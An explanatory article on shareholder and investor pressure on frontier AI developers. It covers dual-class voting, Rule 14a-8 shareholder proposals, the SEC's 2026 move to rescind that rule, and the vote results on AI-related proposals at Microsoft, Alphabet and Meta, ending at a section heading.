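# Shareholder and investor pressure on frontier AI developers

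## Who owns the frontier AI developers and what an owner can do

Shareholder and investor pressure on frontier AI developers is the attempt by people who own or finance these companies to change how they handle the risks of AI. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. The leading American ones are Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta (Facebook's parent), SpaceX (Elon Musk's rocket company, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT).

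Owners press these companies for different reasons. Some expect that a serious accident or a run of lawsuits would hurt the share price. Others, including religious orders and charitable foundations, object to certain uses of the technology whether or not those uses cost the company money. Investors who hold shares in nearly every listed company have another reason, because if one company's AI damages the rest of the economy, their other holdings lose value. The developers also disclose the danger to prospective investors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to prospective buyers of its shares about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

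### Shares, boards and votes

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a claim on the profits, a vote at shareholder meetings, and the right to sell the share. Owning shares in Microsoft, for example, does not make someone a part-owner of each data centre or give them the right to tell an engineer what to build.

A shareholder's voting power can be out of proportion to their claim on profits. Under a dual-class structure, one class of shares, usually the founders', carries more votes per share than the others, and some classes carry none. Alphabet, Google's parent, has three classes, and only holders of Class A and Class B could vote at its June meeting, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Class C shares carry the same claim on profits but no vote.

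Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, sets that person's pay, approves the largest commitments and can dismiss the chief executive. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated, the board directs the company's business. Directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and with reasonable care. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so the law also requires their directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

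Shareholders vote once a year at the annual meeting, mostly by sending in their votes beforehand. The company first sends them a proxy statement, which lists the items up for a vote. Microsoft's *2025 Final Proxy Voting Results* (2025) covered ten items, including the election of twelve directors, an advisory vote on executive pay and the choice of Deloitte & Touche as auditor. Each director needed a majority of the votes cast, but the board normally names exactly as many candidates as there are seats. For the meeting on December 8, 2026, Microsoft nominated John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, while two sitting directors prepared to leave (Bishop, *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, 2026). Shareholders can accept or reject Collison, but the ballot doesn't offer an alternative candidate.

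The same ballot may hold a shareholder proposal, which is a request that a shareholder writes for all shareholders to vote on. In the United States such proposals almost never bind the board because, as just described, the law gives the running of the business to the directors. A resolution ordering them to stop training a certain model would interfere with their authority, and the company could usually keep it off the ballot. Shareholders therefore word their proposals as requests. A proposal for equal voting rights at Alphabet, which the investor network PRI reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, opens with "Shareholders request" and adds that it is "not intended to limit our Board's discretion", so the board could have declined even if every shareholder had voted for it.

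Shareholders make the final decision on a few matters. They elect directors, approve or block most mergers, and must agree to changes in the company's charter, its founding legal document. In Delaware, however, directors must propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it.

Boards pay attention to non-binding shareholder requests mainly because shareholders also elect the directors. Directors who ignore a majority vote can expect opposition at the next election, and proxy advisers, firms such as ISS and Glass Lewis that recommend to investors how to vote, have commonly recommended voting against them. Boards also want to avoid embarrassment. This pressure is much weaker when founders hold most of the votes, because the other shareholders cannot vote directors out on their own.

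### Six levers

The mildest step a dissatisfied owner can take is engagement, which means talking privately with the company, with or without a shareholder proposal to back up the request. It takes few resources, but a large fund can get a meeting with directors, while a small shareholder gets only a polite letter. The effect of engagement is hard to judge because almost all of it is private. When a company changes a policy after such talks, outsiders seldom learn whether the investor caused the change or asked for something the company already planned to do.

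An owner who makes no progress with a company in private can file a proposal for a shareholder vote. Rule 14a-8, the US securities rule that makes companies print qualifying proposals in their proxy statements, lets even quite small shareholders do this, but its future is in doubt. *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, was moving in September 2026 to withdraw from overseeing such votes, and that Microsoft agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027.

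The main attraction of filing a shareholder proposal is that it lets a very small owner put a question to all the others. One of the proposals before Microsoft's shareholders in December 2026 asks the company to report on how well it checks whether customers, including armies, misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. As is typical, it asks only for a report and does not demand that Microsoft drop a customer. A Catholic order, the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, filed it with 55 other shareholders, who together hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) valued the shares held by outside investors at $3.6 trillion at the end of 2025, so the filers own roughly one twelve-thousandth of the company. Yet the proposal won over 26% of the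 vote the year before.

Shareholders can also vote against directors, which requires no drafting or filing and, unlike a proposal, can have a legal effect. At Microsoft, a candidate who fails to win a majority of the votes cast loses. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* require a majority of the voting power present at the meeting, so an abstention works like a vote against. An owner with a great deal of money can run rival candidates, in a campaign that may cost millions of dollars. Both methods send a less specific message than a proposal does, since a vote against the head of a committee may express anger over AI safety, pay or the share price, and the tally does not show which.

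Shareholders can also sue. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues the company's directors on its behalf, typically for failing to oversee a risk, and any damages go to the company. In a securities suit, investors claim that the company misled them about its business and that they lost money when the truth came out. Both kinds of suit concern past conduct, so a court can award compensation for a failure of oversight but will rarely tell a developer how to test its next model.

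The remaining levers are financial. An investor can refuse to supply new capital by staying out of a private funding round, bond issue or stock market listing, which is when investors' money goes to the company itself. AI developers raise very large sums this way. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion when it listed in June, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company that depends on outside money has to care what its financiers think, at least if enough of them agree and no one else is ready to replace them.

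Divestment means selling, or refusing to buy, a company's shares or debt because of what the company does. Campaigners often use the term without distinguishing between selling existing shares and refusing to buy new ones, but selling existing shares doesn't take money from the company. When a pension fund sells its Alphabet shares on the stock exchange, another investor buys them and Alphabet's cash balance doesn't change. When Anthropic listed, the offering included both new shares and shares sold by existing holders. Anthropic stated in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it would receive nothing from the sale of the existing holders' shares. Selling existing shares can therefore put pressure on a company only indirectly, through its share price or reputation.

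### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse. They can leave, like a customer who switches brands, which Hirschman called exit. Or they can stay and complain, like a citizen who writes to a newspaper or stands for office, which he called voice. Engagement, proposals and votes against directors are voice. Selling is exit, and so is a prospective investor's refusal to put in money. Lawsuits fit less neatly because the plaintiff in a derivative suit generally has to remain a shareholder, while an investor with a securities claim may have sold long ago.

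Hirschman was interested in how leaving and complaining affect each other. A threat to leave can make a complaint more persuasive, but if leaving is easy, an organisation can lose its critics. Hirschman had seen the Nigerian railways stay bad despite competition from lorries. The most dissatisfied customers had moved their goods to the road, so the railway lost the people most likely to complain, and because public money covered its losses, their departure put little pressure on it to improve. Selling shares poses a similar problem. An investor who sells out of worry about AI gives up a vote, and whoever buys the shares will probably worry less.

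Many owners cannot threaten to sell their shares. An index fund has to hold every company in a market index, so its manager can influence a company only by voting or speaking up. Such funds are among the most important owners in this field, and their managers hold the largest stakes in Microsoft, according to *Who Owns Microsoft?* (Pritchard, 2026). They will also spread ownership of the newer companies to people who never decided to invest in AI. Index funds and 401(k) plans, the common American workplace pensions, could soon hold Anthropic, according to *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026). The fund manager, rather than the saver, will normally vote those shares.

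### Who holds the votes

A shareholder's voting influence depends on who else is voting. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) gives the founders' shares of the vote at Alphabet's and Meta's 2026 meetings. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) forecasts Musk's share at the time of listing. OpenAI publishes no such figures, so this section relies on ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026).

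| Developer | Open to the public? (December 2026) | Who holds the votes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | One vote per share; no controlling holder | Pritchard |
| Alphabet | Yes | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, 52.9% | Glass Lewis |
| Meta | Yes | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Glass Lewis |
| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Yes, since June 2026 | Elon Musk, about 82% at listing | SpaceX |
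| Anthropic | Yes, since November 2026 | Co-founders, 50.1% on most matters; a separate trust elects most of the board | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | No; filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 | A nonprofit controls the company | ABC News |

Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in five of these six companies. At all of those five except Microsoft, every outside shareholder (everyone other than founders, directors and executives) could vote the same way and still lose. At Alphabet and Meta, most independent shareholders voted in 2026 for one vote per share, but the founders' extra votes defeated them, as Glass Lewis pointed out. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 also had more than one class of stock, according to figures that Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter.

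Shareholder proposals are only requests, and a board can ignore them at Microsoft just as it can at Meta. Founder control matters because it deprives outside shareholders of the one vote that could compel a board, the election of directors. Microsoft's shareholders could remove its directors, so a vote of 40% against management is a warning. Page and Brin sit on Alphabet's board and hold enough votes to re-elect themselves and all their colleagues, so the same 40% is closer to an opinion poll. It may still persuade them, because founders have reputations and because employees and legislators read the results as well.

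Selling shares or refusing to invest does not obviously make up for this. Shares in a listed company are easy to sell, so the seller is easy to replace. Refusing new money should put more pressure on a private company with few possible financiers, but ordinary investors are not invited to fund such a company. A listing lets them in but also gives the company more possible financiers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told the Associated Press that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets", in an interview that ABC News carried. She has since told staff that OpenAI will list in 2027 or sooner, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026).

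Going public still constrains a company somewhat. When OpenAI announced its confidential filing, it said it might wait because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", but it did not say what they were. Because a nonprofit controls OpenAI, shareholder votes are unlikely to be its main worry. Disclosure is a more likely one. A listed company must publish its accounts and the risks it sees in its business, and shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can still read those documents, ask about them and sue if they turn out to be false.

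## How a shareholder proposal reaches the ballot

A shareholder who wants to put a question to a large company's other shareholders would normally have to write to all of them, which few small investors could afford. Rule 14a-8, which the SEC adopted in 1942, moves most of that cost to the company if the shareholder and the proposal meet certain conditions. The proposal on AI misuse that goes before Microsoft's shareholders in December 2026 is an example of how this works.

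### Filing

A filer must have held at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one, and must keep them until the meeting. Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach these amounts. Filing together therefore did not help the investors behind the Microsoft proposal qualify, since one religious order with a handful of shares could have filed alone. Additional filers mainly help persuade the board and other shareholders. The filers' combined holding almost quadrupled from the year before, when 60 of them held $80 million, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice.

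A proposal and its supporting argument may not exceed 500 words in total, and nobody may submit more than one proposal per meeting, even on someone else's behalf. Filers must also offer the company times to talk between 10 and 30 days after they file, according to an SEC guide. Filers withdraw many proposals at this stage because the company offers a report or a change of policy. The rule therefore also gives small shareholders something to bargain with in private.

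A company must receive a shareholder proposal at least 120 days before the anniversary of its last proxy statement. Microsoft publishes its proxy statement in October, so the deadline for a December vote falls in June. AI developers may release several new models between the deadline and the vote.

### The company's grounds for leaving a proposal out

Besides procedural faults such as missed deadlines, the rule has thirteen grounds on which a company may exclude a proposal, and the company must show that one of them applies. Proxy Preview's *Contesting Proposals at the SEC* lists them. A company can exclude a proposal that pursues a personal grievance, duplicates another one on the ballot, or asks for something the company has already substantially done. It can also exclude a proposal that is improper under the law of the company's home state. Companies rarely used this ground, but it has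 become important in the dispute over the rule's future.

The most important ground for excluding AI proposals is "ordinary business", which assumes that shareholders at an annual meeting are badly placed to run a company day to day. Ordinary business includes hiring, choosing suppliers and designing products, and at an AI developer it includes most decisions about models. But SEC staff have long made an exception for proposals about a policy issue important enough to go beyond daily management. In January 2024 Apple and Disney tried to exclude proposals from the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, that asked for reports on how they used AI. The staff ruled that the subject went beyond ordinary business and that both companies had to hold the votes. In February 2025 the staff narrowed the exception, so an issue must now be significant to the particular company and not just to society.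 A frontier AI developer would find it hard to argue that AI is not significant to its business.

A company can keep even a proposal on an important issue off the ballot for micromanagement, which means prescribing in too much detail how the company should act. A request for a report on how the board oversees dangerous capabilities would probably survive this objection, but a request that the company run a named test on every model, and delay release by 90 days if the model fails, probably would not. The more exactly safety advocates specify a safeguard, the easier it is for the company to exclude their proposal. The Microsoft proposal avoids this problem by asking for an assessment of the company's own checks on its customers.

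A company that wants to exclude a proposal must notify the SEC and the shareholder who filed it, with reasons, at least 80 days before the company files its final proxy statement. Until late 2025, SEC staff then read both sides' arguments and usually replied with a letter saying whether they would recommend action against the company if it excluded the proposal. These "no-action" letters were informal and did not bind courts, but companies and shareholders mostly accepted them and so avoided the cost of a lawsuit.

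### The ballot and the right to come back

A proposal that survives appears in the proxy statement next to any reasons the board gives for opposing it. The filer's 500-word limit does not apply to the board. The board must show the filer its reasons at least 30 days before filing the proxy statement, so the filer can object to anything false. Filers who want to say more must do so elsewhere. In October 2026 Investor Advocates for Social Justice made a longer case for the Microsoft proposal in a "notice of exempt solicitation". Shareholders with more than $5 million in a company must file this notice with the SEC when they campaign in writing for a vote without collecting proxies.

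The filer or a representative then has to present the proposal at the meeting. If neither attends and the filer has no good excuse, the company can exclude that filer's proposals for the next two years.

A proposal that loses can return the following year if it won enough support. In 2020 the SEC raised the required levels from 3%, 6% and 10% to 5%, 15% and 25%. The level depends on how often shareholders have voted on substantially the same subject in the past five years, and only the latest result counts. Abstentions don't count, but founders' votes do, which has a large effect at companies with dual-class shares. The table below uses Glass Lewis's figures for the founders' 2026 voting power at Alphabet and Meta, and assumes that the founders vote against the proposal and that all shares are voted.

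| Votes held in the past five years | Support needed in the latest vote | Share of non-founder votes this requires at Alphabet | Share of non-founder votes this requires at Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Two | 15% | 32% | 38% |
| Three or more | 25% | 53% | 64% |

Some outside shareholders don't vote, so the requirement is higher in practice. At Meta, a proposal that has been voted on three times needs nearly two-thirds of the votes not held by Mark Zuckerberg to reach the ballot a fourth time.

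One AI proposal has already fallen short of the threshold for resubmission. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group that files many shareholder proposals, asked Alphabet and Meta in 2025 and 2026 to assess the risks of improperly using outside data to develop and train AI. On the second attempt, the proposal won 12.3% of the vote at Alphabet and 10.2% at Meta, so both companies could now exclude it for about three years. On the assumptions above, roughly 26% of the non-founder vote supported it at each company. The Microsoft proposal won about the same percentage in 2025, which cleared even the highest threshold because Microsoft has no controlling founder.

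### The SEC staff step aside

On November 17, 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop judging most company requests to exclude shareholder proposals for the season that ran to September 2026. The SEC (2025) cited the backlog after a long government shutdown and the large body of existing guidance. A company that still wanted a letter from the staff could state, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The staff would reply that they did not object, relying only on that statement.

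The staff said they would still review requests based on state law, but no company made one that season. On August 14, 2026, they stopped answering requests of any kind and issuing no-objection letters, with no date for resuming, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026). Companies still have to send in their notices, but a filer who thinks an exclusion is unlawful now has to persuade the company or sue it.

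Companies did not exclude proposals in bulk, at least in the first season, although critics had expected them to. *SEC Hangs Up Its Whistle on Shareholder Proposals* (Hunter, 2026) reports that the law firm Freshfields counted 66% of known proposals reaching the ballot by mid-June 2026, compared with 59% a year earlier. The Shareholder Rights Group, an association of investors who file proposals, found that shareholders had filed about 20% fewer proposals and that companies had excluded a similar proportion to the year before, according to Mondaq. Both counts can be right because proposals also drop out when filers withdraw them. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said the "dire predictions" had not come true, according to Law360's *SEC Staff Halt Responses To Proxy Proposal Exclusion Bids*. In July he had complained that companies were "lackadaisical" about excluding proposals.

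One likely reason for their caution is that a staff letter had protected companies as well as filers. Without one, a company that excludes a proposal risks a lawsuit and bad publicity. Hunter cites a count of six federal lawsuits brought after the staff withdrew, five of which ended well for the filers.

Amazon, which makes its own AI models and is a major investor in Anthropic, has been less cautious. Glass Lewis found that in 2025 the company gave notice that it meant to exclude twelve proposals. Filers withdrew three, SEC staff agreed with Amazon on five, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon gave notice on seven, and none went to a vote.

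Seven proposals at one company are weak evidence. Amazon may have targeted proposals that were easier to exclude in 2026, or more of the filers may have given up. But if each proposal had the same one-in-three chance of reaching the ballot as in 2025, there would be only about a 6% chance of all seven failing to reach it. In 2025 the staff rejected Amazon's arguments in four of the nine cases it pursued to the end, so at least some of the exclusions it sought could have succeeded only if nobody checked them. Alphabet gave notice on one proposal in each year, and Meta went from two to none, so the staff's withdrawal has so far made little difference at those two companies.

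### The plan to abolish the rule

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. It mainly argues that Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which gives it power over how companies solicit proxies, does not let it decide which questions shareholders may vote on. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, describes this as a matter for the states and denies any attempt to "silence shareholders". The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) also gives policy reasons: the benefits once claimed for the rule have not appeared or matter less today, the rule forces the SEC to interpret state law, and it has discouraged states from writing their own rules.

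Each side can cite a court decision. In 1947 a federal appeals court enforced the proposal rule against the company Transamerica, which had kept a shareholder's proposals from a vote. In 1990 another appeals court struck down an SEC rule meant to stop listed companies from reducing their existing shareholders' voting rights, partly because states traditionally regulate such matters. The SEC's present argument is close to the 1990 decision. Its opponents can reply that printing a proposal in a proxy statement is a way of informing voters, which Congress told the SEC to regulate.

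Opponents also dispute the economics. James McRitchie, a small investor who files many proposals, collects their objections in *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026). The SEC expects the change to save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on what investors would lose. McRitchie cites research by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe in which share prices rose 1.3% more than expected when a governance proposal passed. The study compared proposals that barely passed with ones that barely failed, which is a good way to isolate the effect of the vote. But it covered proposals on board and takeover rules, so it is weak evidence about AI proposals, which concern other matters and very rarely pass.

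A stronger objection is that the SEC could address many of its complaints without abolishing the rule. In the *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, investors had asked it to consider either limiting staff letters to disputed exclusions or important policy questions, or keeping the federal rules without having staff judge each exclusion. Either option would reduce the staff's workload but would not satisfy Atkins, who thinks the SEC lacks the authority for any version of the rule. McRitchie therefore also asks Congress to create a statutory right to file proposals, which would settle the question of authority.

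The companion change to Rule 14a-4 is more technical but could matter a great deal to shareholders who raise proposals outside Rule 14a-8. A shareholder can already do this and pay to canvass the other owners. Most owners vote by returning a proxy card that authorises the company's representatives to vote on their behalf. If the shareholder gives timely notice and canvasses enough owners, the representatives generally cannot use the cards they hold to vote the proposal down.

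The amendment would let management vote on such a proposal for shareholders who return the company's card. The company would have to describe the proposal briefly, state how it intended to vote, refer to this on the card and add a box for shareholders who did not want it to vote for them, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026). One box could cover every such proposal at the meeting. If holders of 80% of the votes returned the card, and holders of a tenth of those votes ticked the box, management could cast 72% of all the votes against the proposal, most of them for people who had never considered it.

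The SEC argues that companies now feel pushed to put such proposals on their own proxy cards although no rule requires it, and that shareholders would gain a way to opt out. But the default largely determines the outcome, and the SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists reversing that default among the alternatives. A separate set of proposals from the same day would end notices of exempt solicitation, so campaigns like the one at Microsoft would no longer appear in the SEC's public database.

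### What Delaware and Texas would allow

Without the federal rule, shareholders could still make proposals at the meeting itself, subject to state law and to any deadlines and disclosures that the company's bylaws require. *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls these "floor proposals". But the company would not have to include them in its proxy statement, so the filer would have to pay to reach the other voters, which a hedge fund could realistically do but most religious orders could not.

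Delaware law does not clearly say whether shareholders have any right to put forward non-binding requests. Atkins argued in October 2025 that they may have none, and invited companies to exclude such proposals on that basis if they could get a supporting opinion from Delaware lawyers. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said this would have removed most or all of the shareholder proposals on recent ballots at Delaware companies. Leo Strine, then a Delaware judge, and the corporate lawyer Franklin Balotti disagreed about the question at an SEC roundtable in 2007, and it remains contested, according to the governance project SMU CGI. A case in the Delaware Supreme Court could settle it.

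Shareholders could try to avoid the problem by proposing a binding bylaw, which Delaware law lets them adopt. But a bylaw dictating how the board tests AI models would probably be invalid, because it would take a business decision away from the directors. A bylaw requiring the company to print shareholder proposals would be more likely to be upheld in court, but at a company where the founders hold most of the votes, it would still need their consent.

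Texas has clearer and much stricter rules. Since September 2025, listed Texas companies have had the option to adopt a law under which shareholders can submit proposals only if they own at least $1 million of the company's shares or 3% of its voting stock, have held the shares for six months, and canvass holders of at least 67% of the voting power. The dollar minimum is 500 times the lowest one in Rule 14a-8. *New Texas Law Applicable to "Nationally Listed Corporations" Sets Forth Heightened Requirements* (Speck, Meskill and Leitch, 2025) stresses that the limits apply only if the company chooses them, though many boards would presumably want to. SpaceX, a Texas corporation, has put limits on proposals in its own charter.

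Atkins welcomes competition between states for companies because he believes it will produce sensible rules. Webb and Gambetta (2026) report in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* that some investors expect a "race to bottom". The investors' fear seems better founded here, because in most states the board has to propose a move to another state before shareholders can vote on it, and boards have little reason to pick a state that makes proposals easier.

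### Microsoft's promise and the timetable

Microsoft is a Washington State corporation, so neither Delaware nor Texas law would decide what its shareholders can file. For now, they instead have Microsoft's agreement to preserve proposal rights through 2027, which Holloway reported in September. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*, by the newsletter writer Mr. CorpGov (2026), says the agreement came out of a settlement with the NLPC, which had filed a proposal asking the company to keep shareholders' access to the ballot. The NLPC filed similar proposals at Procter & Gamble and Oracle. The existing SEC rule covers Microsoft's meeting on December 8, 2026, so the agreement probably protects only one more meeting, in December 2027. The NLPC obtained the agreement by using that rule, which the SEC wants to abolish. Without the rule, shareholders would have less to bargain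 with when the agreement expires.

Rule 14a-8 was still in force at the start of December 2026. Public comments on the SEC's proposal to rescind it closed on November 20, and McRitchie thinks the SEC could hold its final vote before the 2027 season of annual meetings. Experts told Webb and Gambetta that opponents would probably sue and that a court could suspend the change while it heard the case. Alphabet dated its last proxy statement April 24, which puts the deadline for submitting proposals for its 2027 meeting around Christmas. People drafting AI proposals for that meeting therefore have to file before they know whether the rule will still apply when Alphabet prints its ballot. McRitchie wants the SEC to guarantee that the current rule will govern any proposal already submitted.

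## How shareholders voted on AI at Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

In December 2023 Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal from Arjuna Capital (2023), an investment firm that campaigns on environmental and social issues. The firm wanted Microsoft to report each year on the risks to the company and to public welfare from false information its AI might produce or spread, what it was doing about those risks, and how well its efforts worked. Krist Novoselic, a co-founder of the band Nirvana and a longtime Microsoft shareholder, presented the proposal. He accused the company of releasing its technology "without the appropriate guardrails" (Goldman, 2024, *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings*). The board replied that Microsoft already reported under European and Australian codes on disinformation (GeekWire, *Nirvana's Krist Novoselic and other Microsoft shareholders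 press company on AI safety*). The proposal won 21.2% of the vote (Microsoft, 2023, *Form 8-K*).

Arjuna led similar proposals at Meta and Alphabet in the spring of 2024, a year of elections in the United States and India. The Alphabet proposal won 17.6% of the vote, according to the company's *Form 8-K* (2024). The Meta proposal won 56.3% of the votes not held by Mark Zuckerberg and other insiders, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). That would be roughly 17% of all votes if turnout was similar to 2025's.

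Companies report certified vote counts to the SEC on Form 8-K. Besides the two filings above, the table uses Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), Microsoft (2025), Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2025), Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) and Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026). Alphabet's 2026 counts come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which reproduces them from the filing. Support is the votes for a proposal as a share of votes for and against, excluding abstentions. The filings don't name the shareholders who filed each proposal, so the table shows a dash where no other source here identifies them.

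| Company | Date | Filer | Request | Certified support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Dec 2023 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI misinformation | 21.2% |
| Meta | May 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI misinformation | about 17% (estimate) |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | — | Human rights assessment of AI-targeted advertising | 18.6% |
| Alphabet | June 2024 | Arjuna Capital | Report on AI misinformation | 17.6% |
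| Alphabet | June 2024 | — | AI principles and board oversight | 7.4% |
| Microsoft | Dec 2024 | National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC) | Report on data used to train AI | 36.2% |
| Microsoft | Dec 2024 | — | Report on AI misinformation | 18.7% |
| Microsoft | Dec 2024 | — | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 9.7% |
| Meta | May 2025 | NLPC | Report on data used to train AI | 9.9% |
| Meta | May 2025 | — | Report on deepfakes in child exploitation | 6.5% |
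| Alphabet | June 2025 | — | Human rights assessment of AI-targeted advertising | 14.3% |
| Alphabet | June 2025 | NLPC | Report on data used to train AI | 12.4% |
| Alphabet | June 2025 | — | Report on climate goals | 8.2% |
| Alphabet | June 2025 | — | Report on discrimination by generative AI | 0.5% |
| Microsoft | Dec 2025 | About 60 investors | Report on human rights checks on customers | 26.3% |
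| Microsoft | Dec 2025 | NLPC | Report on data used to train AI | 13.4% |
| Microsoft | Dec 2025 | — | Report on AI tools for oil and gas | 8.8% |
| Microsoft | Dec 2025 | — | Report on religious and political bias in AI | 0.7% |
| Meta | May 2026 | NLPC | Report on data used to train AI | 10.2% |
| Meta | May 2026 | — | Report on climate commitments | 6.9% |
| Meta | May 2026 | — | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% |
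| Alphabet | June 2026 | NLPC | Report on data used to train AI | 12.3% |
| Alphabet | June 2026 | Vancity Investment Management | Report on AI misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet | June 2026 | Trillium | Report on climate goals and data centre power | 7.4% |
| Alphabet | June 2026 | SHARE, for the United Church of Canada's pension plan | AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.7% |
| Alphabet | June 2026 | Inspire Investing | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% |
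| Microsoft | Dec 8, 2026 | Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary and 55 others | Report on human rights checks on customers | Vote still to come |

No AI proposal at Meta in 2026 won more than 10.2% of the vote. Some accounts credit one with about 27%, but that figure belongs to a request for a yearly vote on executive pay, which won 27.1%. The proposal for one vote per share won 26.5%.

### The harms the proposals name

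The most successful AI proposal came from the conservative NLPC. Its wording closely follows Arjuna's from the year before, including the phrase "public welfare", but it concerns improper use of outside data to train AI. In the supporting statement, reproduced in PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, NLPC raises concerns about scraped medical records, copyrighted works and customers' business secrets. It also criticises Recall, a Windows feature that takes screenshots of the user's activity.

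The proposal probably gained support because people of very different politics worry about privacy and copyright. The five investors that PRI lists as announcing their support before the vote are European asset managers, such as Anima in Italy and EdenTree in Britain. Conservative filers do badly when they raise complaints that only their own side shares. At Microsoft in 2025, a request for a report on AI bias against religious or political views (text in PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation*) won 0.7% of the vote.

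The proposal on Microsoft's customers did best in 2025. It followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft technology and set off rival campaigns, as GeekWire reported. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, linked it to the movement to boycott Israel, while the advocacy group Ekō supported it. The filers are making a broader case for the vote on December 8, 2026. Investor Advocates for Social Justice mention the Israeli military's storage of surveillance data on Palestinians, a Chinese surveillance company involved in the repression of Uyghurs, and the US immigration agency ICE. One filer says a similar request at the data-analysis company Palantir won 56% of the votes not held by insiders.

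Energy proposals have drawn moderate support. Glass Lewis reports that a request for Amazon to explain how data centres and AI will affect its emissions targets won 20.1% of the vote in 2025 and 18.4% in 2026, while similar requests at Alphabet and Meta won around 7%. The water proposal at Alphabet won far less support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that all four of that year's AI proposals won more support than the climate proposal, but its figures show that only those on data and misinformation did.

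Shareholders have given even less support to changing how boards oversee AI. SHARE, a Canadian organisation that represents institutional investors, proposed that Alphabet write AI oversight into the charter of its audit committee, the directors who check the accounts. The proposal won 3.7% of the vote. Alphabet pointed to a risk committee it had set up in October 2025. Glass Lewis suggests that investors also worried about overloading the audit committee, and that they rarely overrule a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy. On that reading, the low vote reflected concern about the audit committee's workload and is weak evidence of how much investors care about AI risk.

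None of the proposals in the table concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system, or catastrophic misuse, such as help with building a biological weapon. None calls for a company to slow down. Glass Lewis's survey of AI proposals, which also covers Amazon, mentions none on these subjects either. The closest are the proposal about Microsoft's customers, which concerns misuse by armies as a human rights issue, and the two on board oversight, which could cover any danger the directors chose to consider.

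The pace of development has come up only in the arguments around proposals. Arjuna Capital cited a news report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was "a little bit scared" of AI, and Novoselic complained of a rush to market. The NLPC mentioned an "AI arms race" in its statement, but treated Microsoft's strong position in it as something for shareholders to protect.

The SEC's rule against micromanagement helps explain why nobody has asked for a delay. But a request for a report on loss of control would have had a reasonable chance of reaching the ballot, and filers seem not to have submitted one at these companies. They tend to focus on harms that have already led to lawsuits or headlines, because they must persuade investors who want evidence of a problem. How shareholders would vote on catastrophic risk is therefore unknown.

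### How much support has fallen

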